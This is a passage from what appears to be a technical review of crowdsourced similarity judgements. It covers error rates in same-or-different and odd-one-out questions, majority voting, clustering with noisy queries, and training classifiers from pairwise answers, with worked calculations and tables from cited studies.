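Same-or-different questions also have correct answers when the items belong to known classes. Mazumdar and Pal (2019), in *Semisupervised Clustering by Queries and Locally Encodable Source Coding*, took 100 action films and 100 romantic films from lists on IMDb. They formed 1,000 pairs, with each film in ten of them, and divided the pairs among ten volunteers, who were not allowed to look anything up. The volunteers gave 105 wrong answers when asked whether both films in a pair were action films, and 234 when asked whether the films in the same pairs shared a genre.

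The question about action films is closer to labelling than to a similarity judgement. The person has to know the class "action film" and apply it to each film, and a "yes" labels both. Mazumdar and Pal attribute the gap to familiarity. Someone who recognises one film as a romance can answer "no" without having heard of the other, but they need to know both films to say whether they share a genre.

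A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose people answer both questions by silently naming each film's genre, and get each film wrong with probability e. A same-genre answer is wrong when exactly one of the two names is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). For this to equal 0.234, e must be about 0.135.

The chance of a wrong answer to the action question depends on the pair:

- If both are action films (about a quarter of the pairs), the answer is wrong when the person gets either film wrong, with probability 2e − e².
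- If there is one of each (about half), it is wrong only when the person takes the romance for an action film and gets the action film right, with probability e(1 − e).
- If both are romances (about a quarter), it is wrong only when the person gets both films wrong, with probability e².

Weighting the three cases gives e − e²/2, or about 0.126, which predicts 126 wrong answers to the action question. The volunteers gave 105, which is fairly close. The gap can appear even if people are no better at judging action films, because a mistake about one film makes a same-genre answer wrong about twice as often as it does an answer to the action question. Ambiguity may explain some of the rest of the gap, since many action films contain a romance.

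On the same assumptions, people who labelled the films one at a time would get about 13.5 per cent wrong, and 200 labels would determine the answers for all 1,000 pairs. This is a prediction, because Mazumdar and Pal didn't ask for single labels. It suggests that same-or-different questions are a poor choice when people know the classes and would judge a pair by naming both items, and make more sense when people can match two things that they can't name. They can also make up for producing more errors if errors are rare enough. In simulations with few wrong answers, one standard clustering method sometimes did better with same-or-different answers than Mazumdar and Pal's method did with answers to the other question.

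### The THINGS judgements and their agreement ceiling

Open questions about similarity, such as which of three objects is the odd one out, have no list of correct answers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 objects in THINGS, collected online from 12,340 people, or about 380 per person. Each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average, usually with a different third object.

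When people disagree about a set of three, a model that gives one answer for that set can't match all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy any such model could reach. Hebart and colleagues estimated it by showing the same 1,000 randomly chosen sets to many people. For each set, they calculated the share of people who gave the most common answer, then averaged these shares.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of how much the sets vary. A cat, a dog and a candelabra have an obvious odd one out, but a knife, a table and a candelabra don't. Suppose 24 out of 25 people pick the candelabra from the first set, and they split 10, 8 and 7 on the second. A model that always gives the most popular answer would then match 96 per cent of people's answers on the first set and 40 per cent on the second. Its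 average of 68 per cent is the highest any model could reach.

The real ceiling is also about 68 per cent. Hebart and colleagues repeated the procedure with three different groups of 1,000 sets and got 68.9, 68.7 and 67.7 per cent. An earlier estimate, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 sets, was 67.2 per cent. Guessing would match a third of people's answers. The embedding that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the judgements matched 64.1 per cent, almost nine-tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

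This method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because the most popular answer in a sample may be popular partly by chance. If 25 people picked at random, the most popular of the three answers would get about 43 per cent of the choices on average, rather than 33 per cent. The overestimate is smaller for sets on which people largely agree.

Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* that the odd-one-out task has no correct choice. A ceiling of 68 per cent therefore doesn't mean that people were wrong 32 per cent of the time. Someone who picks the table because it is furniture and someone who picks the knife because it is sharp have both given a reasonable answer, whereas a volunteer who calls a romance an action film has made a mistake.

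Hebart and colleagues also asked some people the same questions repeatedly, to find out how much of the disagreement came from people changing their minds. The ceiling for predicting a person from their own answers was 86.3 per cent. People therefore departed from their own usual answer about 14 per cent of the time, and differences between people account for roughly a further 18 percentage points. The repeats came after only 16 to 20 other questions, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers, and the true ceiling for one person is probably lower. Even so, a model fitted to one person could probably predict that person much better than a model fitted to everyone.

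### Why answers vary and what helps

Some answers vary because people have no fixed threshold for calling two things "similar". Ratings have the same problem at every step of the scale. In the slider experiment, people watching the same green screen interpreted the scale differently, and their errors drifted over time. Li and colleagues showed everyone a preview of the faces to try to prevent this, but because everyone saw it, we can't tell from their study how much it helped. Odd-one-out questions need no scale, and in the face study they were more informative about individuals but not about the group.

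People also compare things in several respects at once. Goodman illustrated his objection to the word "similar" with luggage at an airport. An onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Each could answer consistently and still disagree with the others about which two bags are most alike. People's answers about the faces formed clusters, perhaps because the people in each cluster used the same criteria.

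The obvious remedy is to tell people in which respect to compare the items. Kim and colleagues did this for every group, so comparing the groups doesn't show how much more reliable people are than when they are asked an open question. Mundnich and colleagues told their workers to compare only the shade of green, but 12 per cent of the answers for one video and 18 per cent for the other were still wrong when checked against the true shades. So people still make errors of perception when told what to compare, and their answers no longer show which respect they would have chosen themselves.

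A third difficulty arises when all three items are unlike one another. Nobody has a strong reason to pair any two of a knife, a table and a candelabra, but the odd-one-out task requires a choice. Sets drawn at random from 1,854 very different objects will often be like this, and they reveal little about the similarity between closely related objects. Hebart and colleagues dealt with this by increasing the number of judgements from 1.46 million to 4.70 million. Overall accuracy did not improve (it was 64.6 per cent before and 64.1 per cent after), but predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles improved in seven of eight test collections. Their correlation with people's ratings rose by 0.041 on average.

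Researchers can also ask only about items of one kind, but people still disagree about those. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four answers to each question about images of wood. All four agreed on 47 per cent of the questions, three agreed on 36 per cent, and the answers split evenly on 17 per cent. The paper counts the first two groups, 83 per cent in total, as consistent, but four coin tosses would give at least three matching results 62.5 per cent of the time. The share of unanimous answers is stronger evidence of consistency, since four coin tosses would all match only 12.5 per cent of the time.

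People make errors on near ties even when it is clear in which respect they should compare the items. Mundnich and colleagues found that their three busiest workers became more accurate as the difference between the two distances grew, and an S-shaped curve fitted this pattern well. If the largest possible distance is 1, the curve gives 50 per cent correct answers for no difference, 73 per cent for a difference of 0.05, 88 per cent for 0.1 and 98 per cent for 0.2.

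One possible remedy is to let people answer "too close to call". These experiments can't show whether that would help, because Mundnich and colleagues offered only two options, with no instructions for near ties, and the odd-one-out tasks also required a choice. A third option would stop a guess from looking like a firm answer, but people would again need a threshold, this time for how close is too close. Repeating a question can also identify ties, as the evenly split answers about wood show, but it uses up answers that could have gone to new questions.

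Response time might reveal doubtful answers without the need for extra questions. In the experiment with eight lines, people were slower and less accurate in numbering the middle lengths than the shortest and longest. But slowness does not always mean doubt. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people looked for the odd object in an array and said which side it was on. They took longer when it looked more like the others, yet 98.8 per cent of their answers were correct, so a slow answer mainly showed that the objects looked alike. People also took considerably longer to match lines than to number them, but were more accurate at matching. Researchers who want to give less weight to slow answers would first have to check that people are less likely to repeat them than fast answers in the same task.

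The effect of fatigue is hard to separate from the effect of collecting more answers. In the bird experiment by Verheyen and colleagues, the average ratings were slightly more reliable when each student rated every pair instead of half, even though some students lost concentration. The extra ratings therefore improved reliability more than any fatigue reduced it. Mazumdar and Pal limited each set of 100 questions to ten minutes, but they did not test a longer session for comparison.

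The other items on display can also change an answer. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people treated chrome as similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but not when it was tin. The same person might well give both answers again, since the difference isn't due to carelessness. Researchers usually handle this by averaging over many third items. Hebart and colleagues define the similarity of two objects as the chance that people would pair them, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. This gives one stable number for each pair, but it hides the effect of context.

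Position on the screen seems to matter much less. In the wood experiment, swapping the two alternatives changed the answer in only 5 per cent of cases. Stewart and colleagues report that people's answers also shift towards the item they saw just before, even when they judge relative intensity. Showing each person the questions in a different random order, as Li and colleagues did, keeps this shift from always favouring the same items, but it still makes each person's answers vary.

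## Combining answers that conflict

People can give different answers to the same similarity question, and answers to different questions can be inconsistent with each other. For example, people may put the greyhound with the spaniel and the spaniel with the terrier, yet say that the greyhound and the terrier belong to different groups. A researcher who wants a single grouping or embedding has to decide which answers to overrule.

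### Majority voting

The simplest remedy is to ask several people and go with the majority. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.234, the error rate for same-or-different questions in Mazumdar and Pal's film test. If three people answer independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.126 + 0.013 = 0.139.

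With five people, at least three have to be wrong:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.075 + 0.011 + 0.001 = 0.087.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 23.4 to 13.9 per cent with three answers per question, and to 8.7 per cent with five, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of answers. Getting the error rate below 1 per cent takes 17 answers per question.

This arithmetic fails when people make the same mistake. *Clustering via Crowdsourcing* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2016) gives the example of six places named after John F. Kennedy. "John F. Kennedy Memorial Airport" and "Kennedy Memorial Airport, WI" are the same airport, while "Kennedy Airport, NY" is a different one. Workers who look the names up in the same unreliable source will all give the same wrong answer. The paper cites earlier experiments in which repeating questions reduced errors by only about 20 per cent. If mistakes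 had been independent and as frequent as in the film test, three answers would have reduced errors by 41 per cent and five by 63 per cent.

Voting can even increase the number of errors. Suppose 30 per cent of the pairs are misleading, and 60 per cent of people get each of these wrong, while only 7.7 per cent get each of the other pairs wrong. A single answer is then wrong 23.4 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to 20.6 per cent, but adding more answers raises it again, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong about the misleading pairs. With 15 answers, voting does worse than a single answer, and with very many it gets nearly all the misleading pairs wrong. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) reports that majority voting sometimes increased errors in real answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

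### Answers that cannot all be right

Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible combinations of "same" and "different" answers about them. Three of the eight are inconsistent because they have two "same" answers and one "different". An inconsistent combination reveals an error even when nobody knows the right answers, but some errors leave the answers consistent. A single wrong answer always creates an inconsistency if all three items belong to one group, but never if they belong to three different groups, because one "same" and two "different" answers are consistent. In a collection with many small groups, most sets of three items come from three different groups, so checking for inconsistencies will miss many errors.

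Triplet judgements can conflict too. Suppose people find a closer to b than to c, c closer to a than to b, and b closer to c than to a. Then the distance ab must be shorter than ac, ac shorter than bc, and bc shorter than ab, which is impossible.

Correlation clustering, a common way to resolve conflicts between same-or-different answers, chooses the grouping that contradicts the fewest of them. If every answer is equally likely to be wrong and errors are independent, that grouping also makes the answers most probable. Finding it is hard for large collections, but fast methods can get close.

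A single inconsistent triangle doesn't give correlation clustering enough information to choose a grouping. If a matches b, b matches c, and a does not match c, then putting all three together contradicts one answer, and so does splitting off either a or c. A fourth item can break the tie. If d matches all three, putting all four together still contradicts only one answer, while any other grouping contradicts at least two. *Correlation Clustering with Active Learning of Pairwise Similarities* (2023) proposes asking again about one of the pairs in the triangle, which helps only if the answer can change.

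### Recovering groups from perfect answers

If every answer is right, a simple method can sort n items into k groups. It takes the items one at a time and compares each with one member of every group found so far. If an answer is "same", the item joins that group, and if all the answers are "different", it starts a new one. Each item needs at most k questions, so the total is at most nk. For 1,000 photographs in ten groups, that is at most 10,000 questions, compared with 499,500 for all the pairs.

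No method can do much better in the worst case. Mazumdar and Saha (2016) imagine an opponent who reveals one member of each group, then answers "different" for as long as possible. The opponent can still choose where an item belongs until it has been ruled out of all but one group, so each of the other n − k items takes k − 1 questions, for a total of 8,910 for the photographs.

The drawback is that people have to answer the questions in sequence, because each question depends on earlier answers. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) gives the number of questions needed when a researcher sends them out in r batches. Up to a constant factor, it is

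n^(1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) × k^(1 − 1/(2^r − 1)).

With a single batch, the formula gives n², so asking all the questions at once saves little. For the 1,000 photographs, it gives about 46,000 for two batches and 19,000 for three, and the result approaches 10,000 as the number of batches grows.

Methods like these reduce the number of questions by deducing some answers from others, as *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* (2014) does for matching database records. But deduction spreads errors. In the collection of six photographs, one wrong answer of "same" for a dog and a cat would merge the three dogs with the two cats, making six of the 15 pairs wrong.

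### Recovering groups when some answers are wrong

Mazumdar and Saha's 2017 paper studies a model in which repeating a question always returns the same answer. Each pair's answer is wrong with probability p < 1/2, independently of the other pairs. The answer may be the result of a vote, in which case p is the error rate after voting.

They prove that any method needs at least on the order of nk/(1 − 2p)² questions, even when the groups are of similar size. Here 1 − 2p is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one. Dividing by its square multiplies this lower bound by about 3.5 when p = 0.234 and by 25 when p = 0.4.

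In the proof, only one item's group is unknown. Checking whether it belongs to a particular group is like working out which way a coin is biased, which takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/(1 − 2p)². If too few questions are asked about the item in total, most of the k groups get too few each. Mazumdar and Saha show that for at least four-fifths of the groups, an item that belongs there would then be misplaced with probability at least one quarter. Every item needs enough questions to avoid this, which is why the factor n appears.

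Even if we ask about every pair, we can't recover very small groups. Suppose an item belongs with either item u or item v, and neither u nor v has any other companions. Only the answers about pairing the item with u and with v help decide between them, and repeating the questions changes nothing. The best possible guess is wrong with probability p.

Their algorithm comes close to the lower bound for large groups. It uses a sample size s = 16 ln n/(1 − 2p)², where ln is the natural logarithm, and works as follows:

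1. Pick s items and ask about every pair among them. Score each "same" answer +1 and each "different" answer −1, then find the subset with the highest total. If it has at least s members, it almost certainly comes from a single group and becomes a seed. Otherwise, add another item to the sample, compare it with all the others there and search again.
2. Add to the seed any other item in the sample that has more "same" than "different" answers with its members. Remove the seed from the sample and look for another one.
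3. Compare each remaining item with s different members of every seed, and add it to a seed if most of the answers are "same". If it fits none of them, put it in the sample, compare it with everything there and look for a new seed.
4. Once every item has had its turn, apply correlation clustering to whatever is left in the sample.

The sample stops growing by the time it holds about 6ks items, because at least one group must then have 6s members, enough for the algorithm to find a seed. The total number of questions is therefore on the order of nk log n/(1 − 2p)², only a factor of log n above the lower bound.

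The third step gets new evidence without repeating a question. In this model, asking again whether the greyhound matches the spaniel is useless, but asking whether it matches the terrier, the poodle and the beagle provides more evidence about the same group. *A Theoretical Analysis of First Heuristics of Crowdsourced Entity Resolution* (2017) suggests the same remedy. Mazumdar and Pal point out that labelling has no equivalent, because the only way to check a label is to ask for it again.

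The guarantee is of little use for collections of ordinary size. With 1,000 photographs and p = 0.234, s is about 390, and the proof covers only groups of at least 6s, or about 2,340 items. If the photographs formed ten groups of 100, the algorithm would never find a seed and would ask about every pair. Much smaller samples might work in practice. By the earlier arithmetic, comparing an item with 17 members of a known group gives the wrong verdict less than 1 per cent of the time. Testing 1,000 items against ten groups this way would take about 170,000 questions, roughly a third of all pairs, although some items would still get a wrong verdict on one of the groups.

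The assumption that errors on different pairs are independent may also fail. If people mistake a small woolly dog for a lamb, they will say that it differs from every other dog, so comparing it with more dogs won't help. Errors in the film test probably arose in a similar way, since their number fits people misjudging the genre of individual films. Comparing an item with different members still helps if different people answer and they misjudge different items.

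Finding the highest-scoring subset in the first step can take impractically long, so Mazumdar and Saha also give a faster algorithm that needs more questions. Xia and Huang (2022), in *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit*, reduce the main term in the number of questions to n(k + log n)/(1 − 2p)² and prove that this is the best possible. Their algorithm uses a few questions to guess each item's group, is right at least three-quarters of the time, and then checks only that group thoroughly. Items that fail the check go through another round. At most about half remain after each round, so all the rounds together need about twice as many questions as the first. But the total also includes a term that grows with the eighth power of k, so the algorithm saves questions only in very large collections with few groups.

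These algorithms also rely on every pair having the same error rate, and some need that rate as an input. *Clustering with Queries under Semi-Random Noise* (Del Pia, Ma and Tzamos, 2022) lets an opponent choose the answers to a random share p of the pairs. It shows that nk log n/(1 − 2p)² questions, up to a constant factor, are still enough to recover large groups. Under this model, some pairs can be much harder than others, but the opponent's pairs are still picked at random, so the result doesn't cover an item that everyone misjudges.

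When experts can check the same pair repeatedly and make independent mistakes, the problem is knowing when to stop. Teo, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations*, consider matching patient records between hospitals, where a wrong merge treats two patients as one and a wrong split divides one patient's history. They prove that the wrong grouping hardest to rule out always comes from merging two true groups or splitting one. Their method chooses the pairs whose answers best rule out such groupings, stops when the evidence against them is strong enough, and doesn't require the error rates in advance.

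### Allowing for differences between workers

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Li, Endo and Kashima, in *Label Aggregation for Crowdsourced Triplet Similarity Comparisons*, instead estimate each worker's ability while fitting an embedding to the triplet judgements. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that a worker judges a closer to b than to c is

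1/(1 + exp(−w(d_ac² − d_ab²))),

where d_ab and d_ac are distances in the embedding and w is the worker's ability. If the squared distances differ by 1, a worker with w = 2 picks the closer item 88 per cent of the time, and one with w = 0.5 does so 62 per cent of the time. At w = 0, the worker is guessing. The fitting procedure adjusts the positions and abilities together, so answers from workers who often contradict the emerging embedding count for less.

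The model can also include how difficult a pair is to judge. Each item gets a list of difficulty values, and the values for two items combine into a number that multiplies the squared distance between the items. A small number means the pair's similarity is harder to judge.

To test the model, the researchers took 50 photographs of food and 50 of scenes such as coasts and streets. For each collection, 20 workers answered each of 20,000 triplet questions. The researchers fitted embeddings to small subsets of the answers, used another subset of the same size to choose the settings, and checked how often the embeddings matched the majority of all 20 workers. The table compares models that treat all workers alike with models that estimate ability and, where it helped, difficulty.

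| Triplets | Answers to each | Food: workers alike | Food: ability estimated | Scenes: workers alike | Scenes: ability estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 79.2% | 81.7% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 81.5% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 82.8% | 84.9% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 83.9% | 86.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 84.8% | 86.3% | 84.0% | 85.7% |

Estimating workers' ability improved accuracy by about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. With 2,000 triplets, it improved accuracy more than going from five answers to ten did when the model treated all workers alike. The last two rows use the same number of answers. When the model estimated ability, accuracy was almost the same whether these were repeats or answers to new questions.

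Li, Endo and Kashima also checked whether the embeddings placed items from the same category closer together than items from different categories. On this measure, the simpler models did slightly better for food with 4,000 triplets, although the researchers write that their own models always beat the simpler ones. Their method seems most useful when answers are scarce.

The main test treats the majority answer of the 20 workers as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that most of them share. It also rewards a model for giving less weight to anyone who judges differently from the majority. A worker who consistently judges food by colour would get a low ability score if the others judged it by ingredients. The researchers tried giving each worker a matrix, which could have weighted colour and ingredients differently for different people, but a single number per worker always did better in their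 tests. They suspect the matrix had too many values to estimate from the available answers.

### Disagreement that is not error

Answers can also conflict because people compare items by different features. If one person matches the greyhound with the grey cat by colour and another matches it with the brown spaniel by species, both will say that the cat and the spaniel are different. Their pooled answers can then form an inconsistent triangle even though neither person has made a mistake. If the triangles are mostly consistent within each person's answers but not in the pooled answers, people are probably comparing items by different features.

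Averaging hides such differences. If half the people judge by colour and half by species, the greyhound will on average be equally similar to the grey cat and the spaniel, even though nobody holds that view. A majority vote would produce the view of whichever group was slightly larger. People with different standards of fairness may disagree in the same way about who should be treated alike.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how common such differences are. They asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about American politicians, and each person saw 36 questions twice. People repeated their own answers 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency. They found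 between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Two people chosen at random had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of being in the same group for an animal, and 13 to 33 per cent for a politician.

Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for one word. These figures can't be simple shares of matching answers, because two people chosen at random agree at least about half the time on a question with only two options. The groups are therefore better evidence of lasting differences than these figures are. Participants were also poor at predicting disagreement, typically expecting about two-thirds of others to agree with them even on questions where hardly anyone did.

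In other tasks, people differ much less. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, almost every pair of participants gave positively correlated similarity judgements. One participant's judgements differed from the rest, and that participant reported arranging the objects by shape instead of category. Average judgements would describe most of these participants reasonably well, but not this one.

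### Learning several similarities at once

A researcher who expects people to judge similarity in several respects can fit a separate embedding for each, but this needs enough answers about every respect. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by assuming the respects are related. Their model gives each item one position in a shared space and measures the Mahalanobis distance between positions, using a different matrix for each respect.

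For 200 bird species, six respects and ten dimensions, six separate embeddings have 12,000 coordinates to estimate. The joint model has 2,600 numbers to estimate, made up of 2,000 shared coordinates and the entries of six ten-by-ten matrices. Because the coordinates are shared, answers about a bird's wings can help to place it for comparisons of its beak.

For each answer, this model also needs the respect in which the objects were compared. For the birds, workers saw either the whole bird or a cropped image of one part, such as the beak or wing, so the researchers knew what each comparison was about. They collected about 100,000 triplets for whole birds and between 4,000 and 7,000 for each of the five parts.

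Zhang and colleagues compared the joint model with separate embeddings and with a single embedding fitted to all the pooled answers. The table shows how much the joint and pooled methods changed prediction error relative to separate embeddings, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Agreement is the share of triplets that have the same answer in two respects, and it would be 50 per cent by chance.

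| Collection | Agreement between respects | Error with joint model | Error with pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 53% | 4.6% higher | 8% higher |
| Faces | 59% | 6.5% lower | 56% higher |
| Artificial points, evenly spread | 60% | 26% lower | 40% higher |
| Artificial points, in clusters | 69% | 44% lower | 29% higher |
| Aeroplanes | 85% | 35% lower | 23% lower |

Pooling helped only with the aeroplanes, where the respects largely agreed. The joint model helped in every collection except the birds, where it did better than separate embeddings only when answers were scarce. When the researchers added a new respect to five that already had 3,000 triplets each, the joint model was ahead until the new respect had about 700. The birds were also the only collection in which people made the comparisons. The researchers calculated the other answers from measurements, image attributes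 or artificial points, so the evidence that joint learning saves human effort is much weaker than it appears from the table.

If nobody recorded the respect in which each person judged similarity, a model can try to infer it from who answered. In *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) train a neural network that gives each image two embeddings and estimates how much each worker relies on each one. The model also gives more weight to whichever embedding gives a clear answer for the three images being compared. For example, if two digits are red and one is blue, and all three have different shapes, most people will probably go by colour, even if they usually go by shape.

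In a simulation with four workers who gave different weights to the colour and value of digits, the model ranked their preferences correctly. The researchers then hired 80 people to make odd-one-out judgements about coloured digits and another 80 to make them about dogs, with 100 questions each. With two embeddings, the model picked the right pair in 69 per cent of the digit questions and 49 per cent of the dog questions. A network with one embedding was right in 46 and 35 per cent, and guessing would give 33 per cent. Some of the improvement may come simply from having a larger network.

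This approach needs a record of which worker gave each answer, and enough answers from each worker to estimate a preference. The embeddings are unnamed, so a researcher must inspect them to learn what they represent. For the digits, they clearly corresponded to colour and value, but Lu and colleagues could not say what the two embeddings of the dogs meant. The researcher must also choose the number of embeddings in advance. Increasing it from two to four raised accuracy on the dogs by only three percentage points.

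## Training a classifier from same-or-different answers

Grouping methods sort only the items in the collection that people answered questions about. A classifier is a program that assigns a class to any single item, including new ones. Researchers normally train it by adjusting it until its predictions match the labels on a set of items. If people have only said which pairs belong to the same class, there are no labels, so researchers need another way to measure the classifier's mistakes.

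### Similar pairs and unlabelled items

In *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, Bao, Niu and Sugiyama (2018) train a two-class classifier using pairs of items from the same class and a separate set of unlabelled items. They suggest using the method for sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, because people may find it easier to say whom they agree with than what they believe.

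Suppose 70 per cent of a photograph collection shows dogs and the rest shows cats. If we draw pairs at random, 49 per cent will show two dogs and 9 per cent will show two cats, so 58 per cent will be similar, meaning that both photographs show the same animal. Pooling the photographs from the similar pairs gives a set that is about 84 per cent dogs (49 out of 58), compared with 70 per cent in the unlabelled collection. This difference is enough to estimate a classifier's error rate without labels.

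Let a be the share of the pool that the classifier calls dogs, and b the share of the unlabelled collection that it calls dogs. We can count both. Let D be the share of the collection that it correctly calls dogs, and C the share that it wrongly calls dogs. Then

b = D + C

0.58a = 0.7D + 0.3C.

The second equation holds because a randomly chosen partner matches a dog with probability 0.7 and a cat with probability 0.3. Solving the two equations gives D = 1.45a − 0.75b and C = 1.75b − 1.45a. The classifier's mistakes are the dogs it misses, 0.7 − D, and the cats it calls dogs, C, so its error rate is

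0.7 − 2.9a + 2.5b.

For example, a classifier that correctly identifies 90 per cent of the dogs and 90 per cent of the cats labels 77.6 per cent of the pool and 66 per cent of the unlabelled photographs as dogs. The formula gives 0.7 − 2.25 + 1.65 = 0.10, which is the correct error rate. To train a classifier, Bao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a smooth measure of error that a computer can reduce step by step.

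If the larger class has share π, and π_S = π² + (1 − π)² is the share of random pairs that are similar, the error rate is

π + (b − 2π_S a)/(2π − 1).

The method fails at π = 0.5 because the divisor is zero. The pool and the unlabelled collection are then both half dogs, so a and b are equal for every classifier. The method also works poorly when the classes are nearly equal in size. At 55 per cent the formula becomes 0.55 − 10.1a + 10b, so if a is one percentage point off by chance, the estimated error rate is off by about ten points.

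| Photographs | Dogs, if 70% of the collection | Dogs, if 60% | Dogs, if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| From similar pairs | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| From dissimilar pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row of the table suggests why "different" answers help. A dissimilar pair always has one dog and one cat, so with a 70 per cent majority, the mix of dogs and cats differs more between similar and dissimilar pairs than between similar pairs and the unlabelled collection. In *Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization*, Shimada, Bao and colleagues (2019) prove that similar pairs with unlabelled items usually give the weakest guarantee of the three possible combinations. It also did consistently worse than the other two in their experiments.

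All these formulas require the class share π. If people have judged randomly drawn pairs, we can estimate it from π_S, the share of "same" answers, as π = (1 + √(2π_S − 1))/2. If 58 per cent of the answers are "same", this gives 0.7. The estimate is rough when there are few pairs. With 50 pairs, the observed share could easily be anywhere from 51 to 65 per cent, which gives estimates of π from 0.57 to 0.77. We also can't tell from the answers which class is larger, so someone has to know that separately to name the classes.

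The way researchers collect the pairs also matters. Bao and colleagues suggest asking people "Which person do you have the same belief as?" But if everyone names one like-minded person, 70 per cent of the pairs come from the majority, the same share as in the unlabelled set, so the method fails even though the classes are unequal. It would work if researchers showed each person someone chosen at random and asked whether the two agreed.

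Bao and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 12 standard collections, with 70 per cent of the items in the larger class. They used 500 similar pairs and 500 unlabelled items from each collection. The version that did better overall classified between 68 and 91 per cent of the test items correctly. Putting every item in the larger class would be correct about 70 per cent of the time. The better version did worse than this on three collections, and the other version did worse on nine.

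Shimada and colleagues trained classifiers on both same and different pairs, along with 500 unlabelled items. The better version of their method exceeded 70 per cent accuracy on five of ten datasets with 50 pairs, and on nine with 200. Neither comparison included a classifier trained on labels.

### Keeping the pairs together

Splitting up the pairs discards the information about which items belong together. Hsu and colleagues keep it, and their method works for any number of classes. Their classifier is a neural network that gives each item a list of probabilities, one for each class. If the lists for two items are p and q, the predicted chance that the items match is the inner product of the lists,

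ŝ = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K,

where K is the number of classes. Suppose the probabilities for dog, cat and canoe are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the greyhound and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the spaniel. The chance that they match is then 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59.

The loss is −ln ŝ if the answer was "same" and −ln(1 − ŝ) if it was "different". For these two dogs, it is 0.53 for "same" and 0.89 for "different". Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes both lists towards high probability for one shared class after a "same" answer, and towards different classes after a "different" answer.

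For a similar pair, the inner-product loss is low only when both lists give most of their probability to the same class. If both lists are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the predicted chance of a match is only ⅓. An earlier loss function compared the lists directly, so for a similar pair it reached its minimum whenever the lists were identical, even if they favoured no class. Hsu and colleagues suspect this is why it often failed in large networks. One network had an error rate of 81.1 per cent when trained with the earlier loss, compared with 8.3 per cent with the inner-product loss.

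The network assigns classes to its outputs in an arbitrary order because the loss depends only on inner products. If we swap the first and second entries in every list, all the inner products stay the same. The network may use its first output for cats and its second for dogs, or the reverse, depending on its random starting values. With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million equally good orders. To measure accuracy, Hsu and colleagues match outputs to classes in the way that makes the most predictions correct.

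They compared this training with ordinary training on labels, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

| Images | Network | Error with labels | Error with pair answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG8 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG8 | 35.4% | 36.1% |

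Pair answers did about as well as labels, but training used far more of them. Each batch contained 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and used all 4,950 pairs among them, so one pass through the 50,000 photographs used about 2.5 million pair answers. Training took 140 passes. If every answer were right, people could supply the same information by comparing each photograph with one member of each group, but this could take up to 500,000 questions, ten times the number of labels.

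The loss also treats every pair separately, although answers about overlapping pairs depend on each other. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible labelling of the whole collection, which is impractical. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that considering many answers jointly might work better when many of them are wrong.

Their method did tolerate some wrong answers in another experiment, where a second network predicted which photographs matched. It found only about two-thirds of the matching pairs, and 19 per cent of the pairs it labelled "same" were different. A classifier trained on these predictions sorted photographs from 30 new classes with 74.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.9 per cent for a standard clustering method that used no pair answers. When the researchers allowed 100 groups, as if they didn't know the number of classes, the classifier's accuracy fell to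 71.5 per cent and the clustering method's to 34.5 per cent.

### How many pairs a two-class problem needs

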